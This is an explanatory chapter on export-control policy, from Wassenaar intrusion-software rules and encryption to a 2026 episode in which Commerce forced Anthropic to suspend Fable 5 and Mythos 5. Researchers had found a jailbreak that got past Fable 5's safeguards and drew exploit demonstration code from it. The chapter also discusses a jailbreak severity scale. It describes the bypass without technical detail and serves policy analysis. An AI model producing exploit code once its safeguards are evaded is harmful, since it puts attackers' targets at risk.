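In the early 2010s, researchers found that governments were using commercial spyware against journalists and dissidents. The Wassenaar members responded in December 2013 with new entries on "intrusion software", which they defined as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective measures. The software also had to either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution path so that it would run instructions from outside.

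The members listed the systems used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it. They left the intrusion software itself off the list so that a traveller with an infected laptop would not violate export controls.

EU countries adopted the entries with little protest. In the United States, BIS published a proposal in May 2015 that went further than the agreed text required. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* proposes requiring a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS would normally refuse a licence for any product that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws still unknown to the software's maker. It could also demand source code from applicants.

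BIS acknowledged that the entries covered products for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its network and find weaknesses. It also counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology. BIS asked companies whether the proposal would harm legitimate security work, and received 264 comments.

Security researchers objected that the definition covered their daily work. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit, a short piece of code that proves the flaw is real, and sends it to the program's maker with an explanation. A working exploit usually defeats a protective measure and makes the program run instructions from outside, so it fits the definition. If the maker was abroad, the researcher could need a licence to send the explanation of how to build the exploit. Sharing that explanation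 with a foreign colleague in the same American office could also need a licence, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as a "deemed export". Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The flaws would remain open to attackers while the applications were pending.

The drafting error was to define the software by its technique. Attackers and defenders use the same techniques and differ mainly in whether the computer's owner has consented, which the definition did not mention. The technology paragraph made the problem much worse. Control lists routinely cover the know-how behind a listed product, such as the blueprints and production methods for a machine tool. For an exploit, that know-how is largely an understanding of the flaw, which defenders need in order to repair it.

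Supporters of the entries also had a serious case, because the control could be useful against a real trade in spyware. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export authorisation of Hacking Team, an Italian company that had sold surveillance software to repressive governments, so the company had to seek approval for individual sales outside Europe.

That year the United States went back to the other members and asked for changes, with help from outside security researchers. By December 2017 the members had agreed on three. They used the narrower phrase "command and control" in place of the broad reference to operating or communicating with intrusion software. They exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also exempted software that only delivers updates, and does so with the permission of the computer's owner or administrator.

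BIS published a new rule in October 2021. It took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and BIS finalised it that May. The rule included a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows most sales to most countries. It has tighter limits for government customers in countries that raise security concerns, and it does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to break into a system without the owner's permission. The final rule depends much more on the customer and the purpose than the 2015 proposal did.

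Public consultation prevented a harmful rule only in the United States, where, as BIS noted, export control rules are exempt from the usual requirement to invite comments. If BIS had used that exemption in 2015, researchers would have discovered the problem only after the rule took effect.

### When foreign companies sell the same thing

An item can come off a list because it no longer matters militarily, as with the underwater lights in 2025. It can also come off because buyers can get it from other countries, which American law calls foreign availability. For this, the Commerce Department has to find that a comparable item is actually available from outside the United States in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. Companies can submit evidence and ask for an assessment. The President can keep the control anyway on national security grounds, but must then try to persuade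 the foreign suppliers' governments to end that availability.

In 2014 the trade association for chip-equipment makers asked for an assessment of plasma etching machines, which use electrically charged gas to cut tiny channels into silicon. US manufacturers needed a licence to sell certain models to China, where a local company, AMEC, was already making its own. Commerce concluded that comparable Chinese machines were available in sufficient quantity and relaxed the control in 2015.

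The manufacturers argued that the licence requirement cost them sales and gave AMEC a protected market without denying Chinese factories anything. But two machines can meet the same specification and still differ in reliability, service and spare parts. A buyer who can choose between an American and a Chinese supplier is also better off than one who depends on a single Chinese company.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chip-making tools to China's most advanced factories, and the EU's 2025 update added some etching equipment to its own list. A removal is therefore not always permanent. The newer controls do not show that the 2015 finding was wrong, because they target more advanced production and the American ones have the broader purpose of holding back China's chip industry.

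### Commercial encryption

Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the US government to obtain the keys. Few customers wanted products with this feature. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. At the end of that year the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit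 products. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption of any key length to most countries after a one-time technical review.

Intelligence agencies and the police argued for the controls. Weak encryption abroad let the agencies read messages, and the FBI feared that it would no longer be able to wiretap criminals. The agencies' losses are hard to measure because the evidence is secret, but police forces still complain about encrypted phones and messages.

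Software companies argued that online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and that foreign competitors could sell it to anyone. Courts were also beginning to treat source code as constitutionally protected speech. The benefits of removing the controls are easier to see than the costs, since ordinary web traffic now depends on encryption that the old rules would have restricted.

Some of the harm from the restriction on exporting strong encryption continued after the government removed it in 2000. To comply with the restriction, programmers had built weak "export-grade" modes into web software, and many systems still had them. In 2015 researchers demonstrated two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which an eavesdropper could trick modern browsers and servers into using the weak modes and then break the encryption.

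### Commercial satellites

Control of commercial satellites moved back and forth between the same two departments. In 1996 the Clinton administration transferred the remaining communications satellites from State to Commerce, which made it easier for American manufacturers to launch them cheaply on Chinese rockets. Congress then investigated whether two manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its rockets while working out why some launches had failed. A House committee concluded that they had. Congress moved satellites back to State's list in March 1999. Loral later agreed to pay $20 million in penalties and Hughes $32 million, without a court ruling on the charges.

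The return to State's list affected far more than launches in China. A manufacturer now needed State's approval to share technical data with a customer or insurer in an allied country, and a single American part could bring a European satellite under US rules. The European company Thales Alenia Space began selling satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and some of these satellites flew on Chinese rockets. In a US government survey published in 2007, American space companies estimated that they were losing roughly $600 million a year in foreign sales.

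That figure comes from companies that wanted looser rules, and export controls were not their only problem. Demand for satellites fell after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000, and European manufacturers would have improved anyway. The controls did make it harder for American companies to pass rocket know-how to China, as Congress wanted. But China kept developing its rockets, and much of the cost fell on trade with allies.

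In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could move to Commerce's list without harming national security. A law signed in January 2013 restored the President's power to move them, and the new rules took effect in 2014. Congress kept the ban on sending satellites to China or launching them there. This arrangement addressed the original worry more precisely than the 1999 law, which had put every commercial satellite under military rules because of dealings with China. The correction took about 15 years, largely because Congress had written the classification into a statute that officials could not change on their own.

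The State Department has since made smaller removals through ordinary rules. Its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) took items off the Munitions List that September because they "no longer warrant inclusion", and added others in the same rule.

### Moving AI models down a tier

AI rules need a procedure for moving a model to a lower risk tier as well as a higher one. The US control on model weights was removed without one, and the process was untidy. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the underlying rule, but did not formally do so until 18 months later, in November 2026. The rule was never enforced, and the government dropped it because its policy had changed, not because an assessment had found that the weights no longer needed protection.

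A regulator could adapt the foreign availability test to AI models. Once anyone can download a model that is equally good at some dangerous task, restricting another model for that ability achieves much less. The regulator would need to compare the models on the task itself, with good tools and scaffolding, because models with similar overall scores may differ on that task. Foreign availability shows only that a control has stopped working. If many models can help someone attack a power grid, that ability is still dangerous, and the better response may be to protect the grid.

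## Emergency controls by letter, and the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

Changing a control list takes months even when governments agree on the change. If US officials think they cannot wait, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular item, buyer or destination. The requirement takes effect at once, whether or not the item is on a control list. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment. In June 2026 it sent one to the AI company Anthropic about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all users.

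### How the letters work

The legal basis for the letters is Part 744 of the export regulations, which covers dangerous uses and buyers. Under Section 744.22, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

BIS doesn't have to ask for public comments first. It doesn't have to consult other departments either, according to House committee testimony by its head, Jeffrey Kessler, which S&P Global (2026) reported in July. But if the company then applies for a licence, the Defense, Energy and State Departments review the application as usual, even though they may have had no say in the requirement.

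The government doesn't publish the letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used them fairly regularly for chip exports to China, often before issuing broader public restrictions. In August 2022, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, and the first public rule on AI chips followed in October. The public learned of that letter, and of an April 2025 letter about the H20, because Nvidia had to disclose them to its investors. Both letters left Nvidia free to sell the chips in most of the world.

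### Release and shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised it with senior officials on Thursday 11 June (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

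Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic gave either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered foreign customers inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

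### Partial approval and withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington over the following days. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the annex at any time. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 remained subject to the controls.

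Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments in Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm represented a company suing over the order, but DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, also reported that Lutnick had attached conditions.

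Anthropic made more detailed promises in its own announcement. It would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards. It would also share information about serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stopped the technique Amazon had found in more than 99 per cent of cases. As a result, Fable 5 would refuse more harmless coding requests, which Anthropic would pass to an older model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick publicly mentioned only a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the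 wrong hands.

### What the two sides said happened

Bloomberg published the 12 June letter four days after Lutnick sent it. The letter includes the licence requirement, the legal provisions Lutnick relied on and the threat of criminal and civil penalties. As Gizmodo pointed out, Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity. The reasons for the order therefore come from what people said outside the letter, and most of those people had an interest in how the dispute looked.

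David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable. He said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not heard about a national security threat before then. These accounts may be compatible, because officials could have pressed Anthropic for hours without explaining their concern.

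Unnamed sources also reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic answered that the White House had never raised this. Nobody has said publicly what the suspicion was based on.

Anthropic disputed how dangerous the jailbreak was. On the day of the order, it wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. In its account of 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic also tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat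 overstated.

If these tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. But the officials may also have worried about something the tests only partly address. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. The public could use the same underlying model through Fable 5, with safeguards blocking its most dangerous abilities. A jailbreak report shows only the minimum that a jailbreak can unlock, just as a capability test shows only the minimum that a model can do. A jailbreak that produced something harmless might therefore, with more work, produce something that only Mythos could.

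Anthropic replied that it had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the technique got some of these requests through without giving access to the abilities the margin was meant to protect. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

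In July, Kessler told the House committee that the government had based the order on its evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, but S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no test results. The published evidence favors Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak produced. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether someone could have taken the jailbreak further.

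### What was Commerce controlling?

The order covered the "Mythos or Fable models", a phrase that could mean several things. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model. The way the dispute ended suggests a fourth, the model together with its safeguards.

| Possible object of control | Whom a control would affect | What changed between 12 and 30 June |
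|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone who might obtain a copy | Nothing that Anthropic reported |
| Outputs | Foreign users who receive controlled information | The new classifier blocked more of them |
| Access | All foreign users | Commerce first allowed it for some organisations, then for everyone |
| Model plus safeguards | Users of whichever version has inadequate safeguards | Fable 5 gained a classifier |

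Model weights fit export law best, because a company can send a file of weights abroad. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export rules already cover some model outputs, because they restrict certain technical information whether an engineer or an AI model produced it. The article treats the developer as the exporter, even if a user tricked the model into answering. It cites tests by the Law Reform Institute in which models from four leading US developers each produced information that the State Department's arms export rules would probably cover. The testers asked ordinary questions without jailbreaks, but they didn't build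 anything to check that the answers were correct.

Controlling outputs would be very hard in practice, because someone would have to classify each answer, check whether the information was already public and establish the user's nationality. Lutnick's order did none of this. It named no forbidden category of output, and its licence requirement applied equally to requests for recipes and requests for exploits.

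The order's wording best fits a concern about access, since it covered all foreign users regardless of their purpose. However, if access to the underlying model had been the only concern, a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have resolved it. Officials approved Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards, because they trusted the organisations that would use it. They approved Fable 5 for the public only after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards.

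In effect, officials treated the same underlying model as two different items, depending on its safeguards and its users. This resembles the encryption rules, under which a product with a secure lock has a milder classification than the same product unlocked. When a classification depends on safeguards, a newly discovered jailbreak can make it out of date immediately, even if the developer has changed nothing.

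### The legal arguments

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on was section 744.22. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the section names particular countries, and the law firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government could answer that someone in a friendly country can easily pass a model's answers to an unfriendly one. That would be a reason to control some sales to friendly countries, but a weak one for cutting off Canadian programmers and Anthropic's own staff.

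The other provision was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows Commerce to set "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency review and public notice process that, in their reading, the law requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required. But his explanation concerned "is informed" letters and doesn't obviously cover interim controls.

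Mayer Brown raises a problem that affects both provisions. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. If a model is technology, Commerce should be able to name that other item, but Lutnick did not name one in his letter.

**Is using a model remotely an export?** Under the deemed export rule, giving a foreign person in the United States access to controlled technology or source code counts as an export if it amounts to a "release". Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 BIS rule under which theoretical or potential access is not a release. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code. Mayer Brown notes that the software industry has relied on BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of software as outside the controls if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the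 House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce might reply that customers can extract much of a model's ability by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese companies doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. Such reconstruction is also possible but laborious, and the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. The comparison may understate the danger, since training on a stronger model's answers can improve a weaker model considerably. But because distillation takes so many questions, the risk could justify limiting how many one customer may ask without making every question an export.

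Export rules exclude published information and software, so Anthropic could argue that it had already published the models. Harvard Law Review considers this defence plausible because Fable 5 was widely available. However, Just Security's article on outputs argues that an answer written for one user is not a publication, and Anthropic had never released the weights. The defence also requires saying that the public received Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with the remote-use argument that users received only answers.

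Commerce's list entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, because Commerce did not formally rescind the rule that created it until November 2026. Mayer Brown correctly described a policy of not enforcing the rule, whereas Harvard Law Review wrote that BIS had rescinded it in May 2025, and Rozenshtein wrote that President Trump had done so immediately on returning to office. The entry would have helped Lutnick little, because it covered weights and not remote use, and he would have had to revive a rule that his own department had publicly disowned.

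Anthropic complied with the order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June in Washington, DC, asking a judge to cancel the order. Legion, a US company that makes legal case-management software, employed developers in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5. Because export decisions are largely exempt from ordinary judicial review, its best argument was that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no existing classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model.

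Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The case therefore did not settle whether Commerce had the power it used.

### Grading a jailbreak

Part of the dispute was about whether a narrow jailbreak is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model, and the two sides had no common standard for deciding. In its announcement of 30 June, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

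- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

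After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a fuller draft with a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on each criterion, and the total sets its level. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates it CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if there is no quick fix, but they cannot lower it.

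The draft gives an example of a classification that changes although the model doesn't. Log4Shell was a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. Scores can also rise. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but gets the full score once somebody posts it online. The assessor therefore has to reassess when circumstances like these change, as with any other classification that depends on what is available elsewhere.

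If Anthropic's account is correct, the jailbreak that led to the shutdown would probably be rated CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same things. That rating follows from a choice about what to measure. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. Under the first, officials restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, while under the second they restrict it for having a dangerous ability, even if other models have the same one.

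Anthropic's criteria follow the first approach, which avoids burdening a company for no benefit. The second is easier to administer because officials don't have to track every other model in the world. It also lets them act before an ability spreads, since no government can take it back afterward. Hoefer mainly objects that CAISI can test models but no published standard links its findings to particular restrictions.

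The developer also has a commercial interest in a low score, so it matters who does the scoring. Anthropic set up a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls the programme much more open than usual, because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can warn other developers about the same problem. But it covers only cyber jailbreaks, and most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

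In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system similar to the one security specialists use for software flaws. The system grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria are close to Anthropic's first three.

### What the letter achieved, and at what cost

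Commerce restricted Fable 5 by letter three days after its release. A formal classification request has a 14-day deadline, which officials have often missed, and a change to the Wassenaar list takes most of a year. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, both procedures would have been far too slow. The letter also gave officials a strong bargaining position. Within 18 days they had a new classifier and a promise of early access to future models, although an executive order signed ten days before the letter had made such cooperation voluntary. Kessler told Congress that other companies now knew BIS had tools to use if they did not cooperate.

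The order was much broader than the problem. It cut off American users, whom Commerce did not intend to restrict, and organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems. Commerce's letters to Nvidia had not caused this difficulty, because a chip maker knows where it ships its products. Politicians in France and Britain concluded that their countries depended too heavily on technology that Washington could switch off. Officials could have reduced the damage by starting with the arrangement they reached on 26 June, which kept Mythos 5 available to approved organisations.

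Lutnick also gave Anthropic no written reason for the order and no test to pass. The company had to work out from conversations what it needed to fix. It could apply for a licence, but individual licences suit the sale of chips to a named buyer, not a service with hundreds of millions of users. The letter of 30 June allowed Commerce to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it set no criteria for judging either. It also gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Other developers learned only that officials had some threshold in mind, which Mythos had crossed and their own models had not.

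An emergency control can be public. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have used ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that need control before officials have written a permanent entry. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. That rule took effect on publication, and BIS invited comments afterwards. A similar rule for AI models would have applied to every developer and required BIS to describe what it was controlling, though drafting it would probably have taken longer than a weekend.

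However quickly a letter is sent, it works only if the developer can still withdraw the model. Anthropic could do so because it had kept the weights on servers it controlled.

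## When the use changes but the item does not

A government can use an "is informed" letter to tell one company that it needs a licence. An exporter can also need a licence without receiving a letter, because of what it knows about the buyer. Under a catch-all control, the end use or end user triggers the licence requirement, whether or not the item is on a control list. A company can often sell an ordinary pump to a foreign dairy without a licence, but it needs one if it knows the pump is for a nerve agent factory.

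### What an exporter has to know

The main US catch-all rules are in Part 744 of the export regulations, which is also the basis for the letters. They cover items for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, for missiles, and for military or intelligence users in certain countries. The weapons rules apply even to EAR99 goods, which are not on the control list.

Most of these rules depend on the exporter's "knowledge", which the regulations define broadly to include being aware that something is very probable. Officials can infer knowledge if a company ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more. A company therefore can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask questions.

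But exporters don't have to investigate every customer. Guidance from BIS lets them rely on what a customer tells them unless they come across a "red flag", a sign that the item may be going to the wrong place or person. For example:

- The buyer won't say what the item is for.
- The product doesn't suit the buyer's business, as when a small bakery orders sophisticated computers.
- The buyer offers cash for something expensive that companies normally buy on credit.
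- The buyer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance.
- The delivery address belongs to a freight company.

A red flag doesn't prove anything, and a buyer may have a good reason for paying in cash. The exporter has to ask, and should hold the shipment or take the matter to BIS if the answer doesn't settle the doubt.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation has a similar catch-all for unlisted items. It applies to items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military goods exported from the EU without permission. A separate provision covers unlisted surveillance technology that buyers may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

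In the EU, an exporter that is aware of a forbidden use must tell its national authority, which then decides whether the sale needs a licence. An American exporter would have to apply for a licence itself. The EU's basic test is also narrower because it requires awareness, but member states can extend the duty to exporters who have grounds for suspicion. Two companies in different member states may therefore have different obligations even if they have the same doubts about the same buyer.

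### Checking on buyers

Governments can also send officials to check the buyer. In a pre-licence check, an official visits before the government decides on the application, to see whether the company exists and could plausibly use the item. In a post-shipment check, an official visits after delivery to see whether the item is there and the buyer is using it as promised.

Officials can visit only a small share of buyers. In a 2004 audit, GAO found that Commerce had made post-shipment checks on about 6 per cent of the dual-use licences it approved for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. The officials often didn't check whether the buyer was meeting the licence conditions, and some lacked the technical training to do so. China also limited their access. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if a government prevents a check, BIS can put the buyer on a list of companies it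 has been unable to verify after 60 days. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List, which brings much stricter licence requirements.

A more recent audit, published by GAO in February 2025, found staffing problems in the checks on exported firearms. Control of most firearm exports had moved from State to Commerce in 2020. BIS had no dedicated staff for these checks in regions with a high risk of diversion. It sometimes relied on the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that helps American companies sell abroad. The same employee might introduce an American gun maker to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. Neither agency had guidance on keeping the two jobs separate.

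Firearms are listed items, so the audit is evidence about end-use checks, not about how well exporters apply catch-all rules. But sales to resellers can make both difficult, because the final user may not have placed an order yet, leaving nobody to check. The value of firearms exports was 7 per cent higher in fiscal years 2021 to 2023 than in the three years before the transfer, and GAO attributed the increase to sales to resellers, particularly in high-risk countries.

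The record for AI chips seems to be worse. In December 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that China had ended up with restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, more than a large nuclear reactor typically produces. The estimate comes from the firm's own data, which *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses to argue that smuggling is now undeniable. Even if the true figure were half as large, many chips would have got past the sellers' questions and the government's checks.

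### Renting a chip instead of buying it

An inspector can count the servers in a data centre but can't tell by looking who is using them from abroad. For years such use made no legal difference, because BIS's opinions on remote use exempted rented computing power as well as hosted software, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

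The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 works as an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are for a data centre, in any foreign country, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP.

Suppose a data centre in France has 5,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, each with a TPP of 15,832. Renting 700 of them to a company based in Beijing would provide about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit, but renting out 800 would provide about 12.7 million, which is over it. The control covers chips for use in a data centre that exceeds the limit, so in the second case it appears to apply to the other 4,200 chips as well. A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of two unlinked data centres, keeping both under the limit.

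The control also applies if the use changes after the sale. A data centre that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence before it takes on a large Chinese one. Morrison Foerster point out that this holds even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving them. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case.

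Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, whereas the usual red-flag guidance lets a company wait for a warning sign. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already asked for more on chip sales to China. Its January 2026 rule requires applicants to list remote users with ties to any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised users.

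Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows its users, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security says this is because they "do not pose the same national security threat" as the uses it wants to prevent, such as training advanced models that could help with weapons or cyber-espionage. The exemption lets online shops and social media companies keep renting chips abroad for everyday business.

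The same H200 can therefore receive very different treatment:

| Who uses the chip, and how | US treatment |
|---|---|
| A company in China buys it | Licence needed; decided case by case if the sale meets the January 2026 conditions |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in France buys it | Licence needed; the January 2026 rule kept a presumption of refusal |
| A Chinese company rents it in France, with enough others to exceed the limit | Licence needed; decided case by case |
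| The same company rents the same number for a recommender system | Exempt from the remote-access control |
| A French company with no such parent rents it | Outside the remote-access control |

In the first two rows, a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting the chip in China than in France. This seemingly odd result arises because the January rule left the stricter policy in place for Chinese-owned companies outside China, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained.

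The rule is easier to apply to the customer than to the use. A data centre can look up where a customer has its headquarters, although shell companies can make this difficult. To apply the recommender exemption, it also has to know what the customer is running. A cluster that ranks videos during the day could train a language model at night, and cloud companies often promise customers not to look at their data. They could ask for a written declaration, but they would have to trust the customer to tell the truth.

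### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also classifies many AI systems by use, though its separate rules for general-purpose models depend largely on the model itself. A system's "intended purpose" is the use that its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system that summarises text isn't high-risk in itself, but it normally becomes high-risk if the provider sells it for ranking job applicants.

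A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that it is a product, such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is that its purpose is listed in Annex III, which has eight areas, including education, employment, credit and other essential services, law enforcement and border control. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data quality, keep records and make human oversight possible.

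A system with a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task such as converting CVs to a standard format. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

The European Commission can amend Annex III without a new law. It can add a use that falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided this doesn't lower the overall level of protection. The European Parliament and the member governments can object to either change. The Commission has to consider every year whether the list needs amending, a more frequent review than most export control entries get. But it can't add a ninth area, so if a dangerous use appears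 in a field that the legislators didn't think of, they have to change the Act itself.

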